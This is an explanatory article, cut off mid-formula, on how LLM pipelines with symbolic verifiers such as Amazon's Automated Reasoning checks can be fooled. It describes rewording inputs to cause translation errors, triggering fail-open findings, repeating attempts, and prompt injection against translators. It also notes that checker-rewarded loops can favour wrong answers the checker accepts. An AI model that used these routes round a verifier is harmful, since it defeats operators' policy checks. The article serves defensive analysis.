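# Adversarial robustness of language-model pipelines with symbolic verifiers

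## What is a language model with a symbolic verifier, and what does the verifier guarantee?

A language model with a symbolic verifier is a system of two programs. The language model translates ordinary language into a logical formula, a proof or a structured action. The symbolic verifier, or checker, then applies fixed rules to decide whether that output is acceptable. An airline might use such a system to stop its chatbot from promising refunds that the fare rules forbid.

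Engineers pair a language model with a symbolic verifier so that the model can interpret loosely worded text, which a logic program cannot read, and the verifier can do the exact reasoning that language models do unreliably. The system is weakest where the two meet, because the verifier's decision is exact only for the formula it receives. That formula may differ from what the customer wrote, rest on a false fact, or fall under a rule that nobody wrote down. Someone who wants a particular ruling can target those gaps without attacking the logic.

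### The pipeline and its uses

The pipeline has four steps. The first is translation, also called autoformalization, in which the language model turns the text into a formula and separates the premises (the facts a statement takes as given) from the conclusion (what supposedly follows from them). In "the airline cancelled my flight, so I get a refund", the cancellation is the premise and the refund is the conclusion. Second, the system applies the policy model, which consists of the formal rules and the list of variables they use. Third, the checker determines how the conclusion relates logically to the rules and premises, and outputs the result as a verdict. The checker is often an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with numbers and other data types can all be true together. The last step is narration, in which a language model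 puts the verdict into words for the user.

Three systems from 2023 established this division of labour. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write each problem in one of several symbolic languages, runs a solver suited to that language, and turns the result back into an answer with either fixed rules or a language model. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the model to translate premises and conclusion into first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some" and properties of individuals), sends the formulas to a theorem prover, and takes a majority vote over ten attempts. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the model only to describe the problem as a set of constraints and leaves the whole search for an answer to an SMT solver.

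Those systems solved reasoning problems such as logic puzzles and law-school admission questions. Companies have since used the same idea to check a chatbot's answers against a policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Amazon's commercial service for this, Automated Reasoning checks. Its motivating example is an airline chatbot whose mistaken promise of a refund could create legal exposure. The 2023 systems translated the background facts and question together for every problem, but Amazon's service translates the policy document once, in advance, so that experts can correct the rules before many conversations depend on them.

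In mathematics, a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. Here too, somebody must first translate the theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) treats this as a matter of specification. The checker has to accept the formal statement, and the statement has to preserve the intended mathematics, which it can fail to do even if the proof is flawless.

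A newer use of verifiers is checking an agent's actions. An agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as one that issues a refund. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that in realistic test environments for customer-service agents, some tools carry out any well-formed request without an error, even one that the written policy forbids, so these calls need a separate check. *Soteria* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's entire plan before any of it runs. Each call must meet its tool's conditions, the plan must not get stuck partway, and every possible execution must comply with the policy.

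### One refund policy and three verdicts

Suppose an airline's policy model has three true-or-false variables: *cancelled* (the airline cancelled the flight), *flownPart* (the passenger has already flown part of the journey) and *refund* (the airline owes the passenger a refund). It has two rules:

- Rule 1: if *cancelled* and not *flownPart*, then *refund*.
- Rule 2: if *flownPart*, then not *refund*.

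Three variables allow eight combinations of true and false. Rule 1 excludes the one in which the airline has cancelled, the passenger has flown none of the journey and no refund is due. Rule 2 excludes the two in which the passenger has flown part of the journey and a refund is due. Five combinations remain, and everything the checker can establish about refunds comes from those five.

A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if at least one combination of values makes all of them true, and *contradictory* if none does. Rules and premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every combination that makes the rules and premises true. A solver tests entailment by searching for a combination that makes the rules, the premises and the negation of the conclusion all true. If there is none, the rules and premises entail the conclusion. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and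 colleagues, 2025) explains this method for beginners.

Applied to the conclusion *refund*, the test gives a different verdict for each of three sets of premises:

| Premises | What the rules leave open | Verdict on *refund* |
|---|---|---|
| *cancelled* | a refund if *flownPart* is false, no refund if it is true | satisfiable |
| *cancelled*, not *flownPart* | a refund only | valid |
| *cancelled*, *flownPart* | no refund only | invalid |

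"Valid" means that the rules and premises entail the conclusion, and "invalid" means that they entail its negation. "Satisfiable" is narrower here than in logic. It means that the rules and premises are consistent with the conclusion but do not entail it. A chatbot that gets this verdict should ask the passenger whether they have flown any part of the journey.

Now suppose a passenger mentions only the cancellation, and the language model silently adds "not *flownPart*", perhaps because most people whose flight the airline cancels have not yet left home. The solver receives the premises from the table's middle row. It checks whether *refund* can be false when *cancelled* is true and *flownPart* is false, finds that Rule 1 excludes this, and returns "valid" with a proof. Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof depends on a fact the passenger never supplied. If they flew the outbound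 leg last week, Rule 2 forbids the refund. This is a false approval, in which the pipeline accepts an input that the intended rules forbid or do not support.

False approvals tend to come from translations that put too much into the premises or too little into the conclusion. An extra premise rules out combinations, so it can create an entailment but never destroy one. A missing premise has the reverse effect. A weaker conclusion is easier to prove, so the verifier may approve it when the full claim would fail. If a chatbot promises a refund and a hotel room but the formula includes only the refund, a verdict of "valid" covers only the refund.

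Many ordinary translation errors lead the prover to answer "uncertain" rather than draw a false conclusion. When Olausson and colleagues studied GPT-4's mistakes on a set of expert-written reasoning problems, they found that some translations left out facts too obvious to mention. One problem stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry had read *Walden*. The formulas never recorded that Harry is a person, so the prover answered "uncertain". Compared with letting GPT-4 reason in words, the pipeline gave fewer of the correct definite answers, but its definite answers were more often right. This pattern is reassuring about accidental errors, but offers little reassurance about a user who is deliberately trying to add a premise.

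### Why a contradiction proves anything

If the premises contain both *flownPart* and not *flownPart*, no combination of truth values makes them all true. So no combination makes the premises true and *refund* false, and the test for entailment succeeds. It would also succeed for "not *refund*".

The same result follows step by step. From *flownPart* it follows that "*flownPart* or *refund*" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the premises also include not *flownPart*, so *refund* must be true. Any other sentence could replace *refund* in this argument. Logicians call a logic with this property explosive, and SMT solvers use classical logic, which is explosive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, and notes that hidden contradictions can generate spurious answers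 when computers draw inferences from stored information.

Two premises can be consistent with each other but conflict once a rule is applied, as *FlownPart* and *refund* do under Rule 2. A checker that tested only for entailment would approve any request from a user who got such a pair into the premises. Designers can prevent this by first testing whether the rules and premises are satisfiable together. Amazon's service does this and returns a separate finding, "impossible", ahead of the other verdicts.

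### A conditional guarantee

The answer the user receives is right if the translation is faithful, the rules are complete, the facts are true and the report matches the verdict. An attacker can try to make any of these conditions fail.

The designers of these systems acknowledge that the guarantee depends on correct translation. Ye and colleagues claim a proof of correctness only if the model has parsed the problem correctly, and Pan and colleagues make their claim on the same condition. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns customers that the translation step may contain errors and promises soundness only for the step after it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee "powerful but conditional".

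A translation is faithful, roughly, if the formula means what the original text means. More exactly, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, say that given the intended meanings of the symbols and the background rules, the formula must hold if and only if the text is true. Faithfulness therefore depends on those meanings and rules as well as on the formula. Nothing inside the solver connects *flownPart* to flying. If the translator took it to mean "has checked in for part of the journey", the solver would run exactly as before and return equally well-proved verdicts about check-in instead of flying.

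The solver's verdict also doesn't reveal a translation mistake. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the translation turns "greater than" into "less than". The correct and incorrect formulas are both satisfiable, so the solver returns the same result for each. How often translation fails depends heavily on the task and the target language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on verifying agents' plans, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Those figures don't carry over to a policy with three true-or-false variables, but they show that a formula can have correct syntax and still have the wrong meaning.

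A complete policy model needs all the relevant variables as well as all the relevant rules. If the airline also refuses refunds to passengers who have accepted a travel voucher, but the model has no variable for vouchers, the translator cannot record the voucher even when a passenger mentions it. This is a rule omission, a case that the rules should cover but for which no rule or variable exists. Brunello and colleagues show that such limits arise even in simple cases. If a vocabulary has a single property for "passed some exam", no formula in it can express which exam a student passed, however good the translator is.

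The solver does not check whether the facts it receives are true. It takes *cancelled* as given, whether the word came from the airline's records or from a passenger who made it up. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* accordingly defines a valid response as one that is correct "given the premises and your policy rules". A database lookup can check the facts if the pipeline includes one and the database is right.

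The condition on the report is needed because a proof applies to a formula, while the user reads a sentence. For this reason, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, model narration as a separate step and show that its output can contradict a correct verdict.

The guarantee also assumes that the solver works correctly and reaches a verdict. Solver bugs are the easier problem to handle, because many solvers can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. If the solver runs out of time or otherwise reaches no clear verdict, designers must choose whether the system lets the input through (fail open) or holds it back (fail closed).

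### Four sources of trouble

An honest user can accidentally make the pipeline fail. A passenger who writes "I only made it as far as Frankfurt" has flown part of the journey, but a translator that relies on more explicit wording may omit *flownPart* or set it wrongly. Because honest users aren't trying to cause these errors, testing on a representative sample of ordinary messages gives a reasonable estimate of how often they occur.

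The same estimate is much less informative about a user who wants a favourable ruling. Such a user can reword a request until some version passes, leave out the inconvenient leg of the journey, or lie about it. If the translator fails on one message in a hundred, an honest passenger will rarely trigger a failure, but a persistent one can search for a wording that does and reuse it. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who knows the defence and designs inputs against it.

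In prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, email or document that the language model later reads. This text can make the model depart from its operator's instructions, and the user can be the victim. Huang and Deng consider an attacker who controls only some of the text that reaches the model and cannot change the verdict, the model's weights or the operator's instructions. In the adaptive version of their attack, the attacker knows the operator's instructions and writes the planted text to counter them.

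The remaining source is the language model itself, when something in the system rewards acceptance. AWS recommends a rewriting loop. If the checker does not find an answer valid, the application sends the model the findings and the relevant rules, asks for a new version and checks again, typically for at most two to five rounds. The model presumably fixes the answer in most cases, but the loop ends at the first version the checker accepts, which may be one the translator misread. Pan and colleagues used a related loop on the formulas themselves, with the solver's error messages as feedback. This repairs formulas that fail to run but does not catch formulas that run and mean the wrong thing. Training a model with the checker's approval as its reward also selects for accepted answers, over far more attempts, and can therefore favor wrong answers that the checker accepts even if the model has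 no intention to deceive.

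## How does a deployed checker reach a verdict, and how often is it wrong?

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) is a commercial checker whose developers have published its design and error rates. One part builds the policy model in advance, and the other translates and checks each exchange between customer and chatbot.

### Building the policy model

Language models are less reliable on long documents, so ARc first cuts the policy into short spans. According to An and colleagues, a language model then picks out the statements in each span that can be expressed in logic and writes variables and rules for them. If the output has a syntax error, ARc sends the faulty lines back to the model to repair, along with the reason they failed.

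ARc then joins the spans. It computes an embedding of each variable's text (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), merges variables with similar embeddings, and renames variables that have the same name but different meanings. A mistaken merge would affect every later verdict that used the variable, and it could be hard to spot because a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

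Experts can correct the model before it goes into use. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can also run tests and read the rules in structured English, which ARc generates from fixed templates rather than with a language model that could add made-up content. If a test written in ordinary language gives the wrong result, the rules or the translation may be wrong. The solver can also generate test cases directly from the rules. These skip the translation, so an unexpected result must come from the rules.

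Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells ARc, has since automated more of this work. ARc now produces a fidelity report, which AWS says scores how much of the source document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two further tools. One changes the policy until it passes tests the customer has written, though passing is good evidence only for the kinds of cases those tests cover. The other rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer.

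### Translating the conversation three times

At run time, language models translate the question and answer into pairs of premises and conclusions. Developers can label text as coming from the user or the chatbot, but AWS notes that the labels don't determine which statements become premises. That depends on the models' translation, and an extra premise can change a verdict from "satisfiable" to "valid".

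The models rely heavily on the description attached to each variable. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a model records "2 years" of service as 2 months instead of 24 because the description has too little detail. AWS warns in the same document that wrong values can produce an incorrect "valid" result.

To catch such mistakes, ARc has three language models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare the results. For premises *P* and conclusion *C*, the confidence score is the share of translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" and are consistent with *P*. The second condition is needed because a translation that contradicts *P* would entail "if *P*, then anything". If two models translate an answer as promising a refund and the third translates it as refusing one, the majority translation scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. By default,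 ARc accepts only a score of 3/3.

Comparing translations by logic lets two formulas agree even if they look different. But entailment runs in one direction, so a translation with an invented premise can score higher than a faithful one. In the example of the airline passenger who mentions only the cancellation, suppose that one model adds "not *flownPart*" and the other two don't. "If *cancelled*, then *refund*" entails "if *cancelled* and not *flownPart*, then *refund*", because an extra condition makes the claim weaker. Under the published formula, the translation with the added premise therefore scores 3/3 and goes on to a verdict of "valid", while the faithful one scores 2/3 and counts as ambiguous.

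AWS tells developers to take the worst finding as the overall result. Here the worst finding is "ambiguous", so an application that follows the advice does not approve the refund. But if all three models add the same premise, their outputs agree and the application wrongly approves the refund.

### The seven findings

ARc tests for seven findings in a fixed order and returns the first that applies:

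| Finding | When ARc returns it |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| No translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the negation of the conclusion |
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
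| Satisfiable | The rules and premises entail neither |

With any of the first three, the solver gives no verdict on whether the answer complies with the policy.

An and colleagues demonstrate the process on a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75 percent of that. Seniors get a 40 percent discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, in blocks of five, and use them to pay up to half the fee. Anyone who uses credits has their discount capped at 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the final amount the visitor spends.

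A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that the money is not enough. The sums come out as follows:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 on credits, or $32.125 |
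| With tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can get in with about six cents to spare, but only by accepting a smaller discount. The solver finds one scenario in which the park allows entry and another in which it doesn't, so the verdict on the chatbot's answer is "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both considered the credits, dismissed them because of the smaller discount, and approved the answer.

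Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, which is a stronger criticism than ARc's verdict of "satisfiable". The visitor was asking whether there is some way to pay. The formula describes a single visit, on which the visitor may or may not have bought credits. ARc's logic has no quantifiers such as "there is", so it can't directly express the visitor's question. If the chatbot had correctly answered "yes" without mentioning credits, ARc would also have returned "satisfiable" and blocked that answer, as it blocked the wrong one.

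### Results on a benchmark

An and colleagues measured both kinds of error on ConditionalQA-logic, a test set they built from an existing collection of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. The test set has 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. Of those 186, 112 contradict the source document (for example, because the researchers swapped "yes" and "no"), 56 lack a necessary condition, 4 combine contradictory answers, and 14 respond to questions the document can't answer.

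Because language models can translate the same text differently each time, the researchers ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the policy models by hand, so the results include errors in the rules as well as in the translation.

With three agreeing translations, ARc wrongly approved 10 of the 558 decisions that should not have been "valid", a false-approval rate of 1.8 percent. It approved 169 of the 1,131 that should have been "valid", a recall of 14.9 percent. Its soundness rate, which is one minus the share of false approvals among all 1,689 decisions, is 99.4 percent.

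| Method | Soundness rate | False approvals (of 558) | False-approval rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three of three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 14 | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 30 | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 | 8.8% | 55.0% |
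| LINC | 99.9% | 1 | 0.2% | 6.6% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 false approvals, but also removed almost half the correct approvals. The reduction in false approvals is far smaller than three independent checks would give. If each translation failed independently 4.8 percent of the time, all three would fail together about once in 9,000 decisions. The actual rate was one in 56. Shared causes must explain much of the difference. The models may misread the same phrases in the same way, and all three translations are checked against the same unvetted rules, so a wrong rule affects all three.

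The language-model judges in the table assessed each answer against the policy without a solver. The judge with extended thinking (time to reason before answering) approved far more of the correct answers than ARc did, but made almost five times as many false approvals. Most of that gap arises because ARc approved far fewer answers. Of the answers ARc approved, 5.6 percent were wrong, compared with 7.3 percent for the judge. At that error rate, the judge would have made about 13 false approvals if it had approved only as many answers as ARc, which made 10. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so the comparison may look different with current models in both roles.

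LINC, one of the 2023 systems, wrongly approved one answer. But it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions and approved even fewer correct answers than ARc.

### Why the soundness rate looks better than the risk

The soundness rate is the share of all decisions that aren't false approvals. Decisions about correct answers can't be false approvals, so the rate tends to be higher on tests with more correct answers. If only one answer in a hundred broke the policy, a checker that approved everything would have a soundness rate of 99 percent, which is Amazon's target. On ConditionalQA-logic, where a third of the answers should fail, the same checker would score 67 percent.

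An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a given request is to get a wrongful approval. That is a sensible question for ordinary traffic. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a checker for withholding approval, so they also report recall.

Unlike ordinary traffic, an attacker's attempts to get a forbidden answer approved should all be rejected, so the relevant figure is the false-approval rate. If the test had contained only such attempts, the same false-approval rate would have given a soundness rate of 98.2 percent, below Amazon's target.

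AWS's marketing makes these measures harder to tell apart. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. Neither announcement explains how AWS measured it. In the published benchmark, ARc's soundness rate exceeded 99 percent, but its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions it got right, was 42.4 percent because it rejected most of the correct answers.

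### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a false approval, the chance of at least one false approval in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.018 and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The chance is about 17 percent for ten attempts and 84 percent for a hundred. With a single translation instead of three, the chance for 50 attempts would be about 92 percent.

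AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has applied the same arithmetic to agents' accidental mistakes. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he told a conference audience that an error rate of 0.1 percent per step leaves only about a 35 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps.

The false-approval rate would have to be about one in 5,000 to keep an attacker with 50 attempts below a 1 percent chance of success. This benchmark is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if ARc had made no false approvals in 558 independent decisions, a true rate as high as 0.5 percent would still have been plausible. The actual test provides weaker evidence than 558 independent decisions would, because it ran 186 items three times each. The ten false approvals could have come from as few as four items.

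An attacker's attempts are also not independent, so the 60 percent could be too high or too low. It would be too high if failures were concentrated in a few requests. If 1.8 percent of forbidden requests always got through and the rest never did, someone who repeated one request 50 times would still have only a 1.8 percent chance of success, because either the first attempt would work or none would. An operator can also limit the number of attempts or have a person review an account that keeps failing. With a chatbot, the attacker also has to get the chatbot to produce the forbidden answer before the checker can wrongly approve it.

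But an attacker can learn from each failure. When ARc labels an answer "satisfiable", it returns one scenario in which the conclusion is true and another in which it is false. AWS suggests using these scenarios to write clarifying questions for the user. The question "Have you already flown part of the journey?" helps an honest passenger, but a dishonest one can also learn from it which fact matters. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse or share it, and later attempts may succeed almost every time.

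The 1.8 percent figure is also an uncertain starting point. The researchers made most of the incorrect items by mechanically editing correct answers, and they acknowledge that these edits may not represent the errors that language models make. They represent deliberate attacks even less well, since nobody chose an item because the translators were likely to misread it. A skilled attacker could succeed in much more than 1.8 percent of attempts, though an unskilled one might succeed less often against a carefully vetted policy.

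### When the checker gives no verdict

An attacker may not need a false approval, because ARc operates only in what AWS calls detect mode, which reports findings but doesn't block anything. The developer's application decides what the user sees, so the developer must choose whether it fails open or closed.

AWS gives different advice for each of the three findings without a verdict:

- For an ambiguous translation, the application should ask the user to clarify, using the competing readings that ARc returns.
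- For text that is too complex, it should split the text into smaller parts or tell the user that it could not verify the response.
- For text with no translation, AWS assumes that the content is off-topic and suggests serving the response without this check or passing it to other filters.

ARc returns "no translations" if an airline customer asks about the weather, and serving the unchecked response is reasonable in that case. But ARc returns the same result for a relevant statement if the policy model has no variable for it. An application that follows the advice literally serves the response unchecked in both cases.

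Partly translated text is easier to overlook. AWS's sample code for combining several findings ranks "no translations" as the least severe, below even "valid", so if the solver verifies one claim in an answer and the models can't translate another, the combined result is "valid". Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS tells developers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign, but a developer who looked only at the combined result wouldn't know that any content was untranslated.

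The guidance is also inconsistent about what to do when repeated rewriting fails to produce a valid answer. Under one passage, the developer should block answers that contradict the policy and return a fallback message. Under another, in the advice on rewriting, the application may also return the best response so far with a warning. This second option fails open, so a customer seeking a refund could receive a written promise of one that contradicts the policy.

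ARc is so cautious that an application that failed closed, serving only "valid" answers, would have held back 85 percent of the correct ones on the benchmark. Expert vetting of the policy can reduce that share. An and colleagues argue that these cases are deferrals rather than failures, because the application can revise the answer or send the customer to a human agent. But if the company has too few agents, the developer will be tempted to let "satisfiable" or ambiguous answers through, or to lower the agreement threshold, which AWS recommends only as a last resort. On the benchmark, requiring just two of three translations to agree raised recall by only two percentage points and increased false approvals from 10 to 14.

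If an application fails open on some finding, meaning it lets the answer through, an attacker can try to trigger that finding. This may be much easier than getting three models to make the same mistake. Very long text can exceed the size limits. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, exponents or irrational numbers in the constraints can also make the solver time out or return "too complex". The measured false-approval rate doesn't cover these attacks, because the solver never reaches a verdict on the answer.

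A mistake in the developer's code can also leave every message unchecked. Two of the APIs for calling a model run the check only if the developer has tagged the text to be checked. If the tags are missing, the request succeeds without an error message and ARc checks nothing. AWS tells developers to confirm that a usage counter rises above zero, because a count that stays at zero is a sign that the check isn't running.

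AWS's newer product for agents, Greenlight, is stricter. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, checks each tool call and blocks those that violate an approved policy. It denies access to tools and network destinations unless a team has allowed it, and it enforces the policy outside the agent's own software, where the agent can't change it. A language model drafts the policies from company documents, and a proof that an agent obeys a rule can't show that the rule is what the company meant. Garman's claim, quoted by ITWeb, that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" is therefore too strong.

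### Prompt injection

ARc doesn't protect against prompt injection, and AWS puts this first in its list of things the service doesn't do. ARc validates whatever text it receives, including text an attacker has manipulated. AWS advises customers to add a separate content filter for such attacks.

That filter also depends on correct setup. Instructions from operators and attackers can look alike, so AWS tells developers to tag the user's input, and in its example the filter examines only the tagged part. A developer who tags the user's message but not a retrieved web page or email could leave instructions planted there unexamined.

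Planted text could affect ARc in two places. It could cause the chatbot to write a forbidden answer, which the solver would still reject if the translation and rules were right. It could also reach the translators, which are language models too, through the text they translate. If it made all three translators add the same false premise or drop the same claim, their agreement would give the wrong translation a perfect confidence score. ARc's published benchmark contains no attacks of this kind, so it doesn't measure how often they would work.

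## How can rewording an input change what the checker sees?

Ordinary rewording can mislead a translator, so an attacker may not need to plant instructions. The solver compares only symbols and has no access to the original words. If a passenger writes "I flew the outbound leg" in one sentence and "half my ticket is used" in another, the solver treats these as one fact only if the translator gives them the same symbol. The passenger's choice of words can therefore change the verdict even when the facts and rules stay the same.

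### The kinds of translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into mistranslations, fabrications, omissions and contradictions. The table applies most of these categories to the airline and adds another, symbol drift. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "for some x".

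| Error | Faithful formula | Formula written instead | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | P → Q | P ∧ Q | "If you cancel, I get a refund" becomes "you cancelled and I get a refund" |
| Wrong direction | P → Q | Q → P | "A refund requires a cancellation" becomes "a cancellation guarantees a refund" |
| Wrong negation | ¬P | P | "I haven't flown" becomes "I have flown" |
| Wrong quantifier | ∀x P(x) | ∃x P(x) | "You cancelled every flight" becomes "you cancelled some flight" |
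| Wrong scope | ∀x (P(x) → Q) | (∀x P(x)) → Q | "If you cancel any flight, you owe a refund" becomes "if you cancel every flight, you owe a refund" |
| Wrong predicate | P(x) | R(x) | A delay becomes a cancellation |
| Dropped condition | ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) | ∀x Q(x) | "Passengers who haven't flown get a refund" becomes "all passengers get a refund" |
| Missing premise | P | nothing | "I used the outbound leg" disappears |
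| Added assumption | nothing | P | "Has not flown" appears, though the passenger never mentioned it |
| Conclusion as premise | nothing | the conclusion | "You owe me a refund" becomes an established fact |
| Contradiction | P | P and ¬P | The passenger both has and hasn't flown |
| Symbol drift | P(a), P(a) | P(a), R(a) | "Flew the outbound leg" and "used half the ticket" get separate symbols |

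The pipeline determines which of these errors a user can cause. Amazon's checker translates its rules in advance and has no quantifiers, so a customer's message can't change the scope of a rule. The wording of a message is more likely to produce a wrong negation, a wrong variable, or a missing or added premise. An error in a rule is harder for a user to cause, but it affects every customer.

When people argue their own case, the translator can easily mistake their conclusion for a premise. A passenger who writes "the airline cancelled, so you owe me a refund" has stated both a fact and a demand. If the translator records both as premises, the solver receives *cancelled* and *refund*. These are consistent with the airline's two rules, so a test for contradictions finds nothing wrong. They also entail *refund*, because it is one of the premises, so the verdict is "valid".

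A wrong predicate can also be hard to spot. In one problem that Kim and colleagues examined, "a design by Max" meant one that Max created. DeepSeek-R1 formalized it as a design that Max adores, and reached the wrong answer with a correct proof. The researchers used a second language model to judge whether translations were faithful, and it did not flag this error.

### Which way an error fails

A translation error does harm only if the application acts on the resulting verdict, which it can do in two ways. A strict gate approves a request only if the checker returns "valid", while a lenient gate blocks one only if the checker returns "invalid". Suppose a passenger writes that the airline cancelled the return flight and adds, "I used the outbound leg." Under Rule 2, no refund is due.

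| What the translator records | Verdict on *refund* | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cancelled*, *flownPart* (faithful) | invalid | withholds approval | blocks the claim |
| *cancelled* (the second sentence is lost) | satisfiable | withholds approval | lets the claim through |
| *cancelled*, not *flownPart* (the second sentence is reversed) | valid | approves the claim | lets the claim through |

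If the translator does not map "I used the outbound leg" to *flownPart*, the lenient gate fails but the strict one still works. Leaving out a premise never makes a new conclusion provable, so any refund proved from the incomplete translation could also be proved from a faithful one. The lenient gate rejects a claim only if it can prove that the claim breaks the rules, and that proof may depend on the missing premise.

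Symbol drift gives one concept two symbols, which has the same effect as leaving out the premise that they mean the same thing. Drift can therefore prevent the solver from proving something true, but by itself it cannot make an unsupported conclusion provable.

This protection can fail when the translation hides a contradiction. If a passenger says in one sentence that they have flown no part of the trip and in another that they used the outbound leg, a faithful translation contains a contradiction and the checker returns "impossible". If the translator drops the second sentence or gives it a different symbol, the contradiction disappears and the checker returns "valid". The strict gate then approves a message it should have rejected.

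The argument also depends on the checker treating unstated facts as unknown. Some rule engines instead treat a fact as false if they can't establish it. With such an engine, losing *flownPart* has the same effect as recording "not *flownPart*", and both gates let the claim through. A developer who fills in missing values with defaults creates the same problem.

Errors that strengthen the premises or weaken the conclusion can make the strict gate approve something it shouldn't, so the same error can be dangerous in one and harmless in the other. For example, dropping the condition from "passengers who haven't flown get a refund" makes the statement stronger. If the statement is one of the rules, the checker will approve refunds for people who have flown. If it is a chatbot's claim to a customer, the checker has more to prove and will probably withhold approval.

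An attacker facing a lenient gate therefore needs only a wording that the translator fails to recognize. Against a strict gate, the attacker usually needs a wording that makes the translator record something false, add something, or leave out part of the claim. Researchers have measured recognition failures much more thoroughly than these other errors.

### Symbol drift in reworded problems

The most detailed study is *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025). They noticed that standard logic benchmarks use the same expression for a concept every time, which makes translation unrealistically easy. In a first experiment, they reworded problems by hand, with at most two changes per problem, and had GPT-4 translate them for a solver. Accuracy fell by about 0.27 on average when they replaced an explicit mention with a pronoun or an indirect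 description, about 0.22 when they used synonyms, about 0.13 when they changed a word's part of speech, and about 0.11 when they changed the sentence structure.

The pattern makes sense if the difficulty lies in matching expressions to each other. A sentence rewritten in the passive voice usually keeps its nouns and verbs, so the translator can still match it to other sentences about the same concept. When "the pupil" replaces "the student" in a later sentence, the translator has to infer that both refer to the same person.

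The researchers then built a larger test, SoLT, from five existing datasets. Their program finds every expression that occurs at least twice in a problem. It collects alternatives from two databases of synonyms and paraphrases. A language model supplies alternatives when the databases have none, and also rewrites whole sentences. The program discards any new sentence whose embedding similarity to the original is below 0.90. Finally, a language model picks one version of each sentence so that the same concept appears in as many different forms as possible.

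Embedding similarity is weak evidence that two sentences are logically equivalent, since adding a "not" may change an embedding very little. The human checks are more convincing. Three annotators with doctoral-level training, who had not helped build the test, compared 100 pairs from each dataset and gave average scores between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning and reasoning. Other participants answered 200 questions in one version or the other and got at least 94 percent right in both.

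Li and colleagues report that language models' accuracy fell from 51 to 24 percent on the reworded problems. Their detailed results show higher accuracy both before and after rewording, but a similar drop. Averaged over six tasks (five datasets, one of them run with two solvers), GPT-4 fell from 88 to 57 percent, DeepSeek-V3 from 86 to 49 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 72 to 37.

To find out whether drift was responsible, the researchers defined a Symbol Dispersion Score:

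SDS = (1/|V|) · Σ (|f(v)| − 1)

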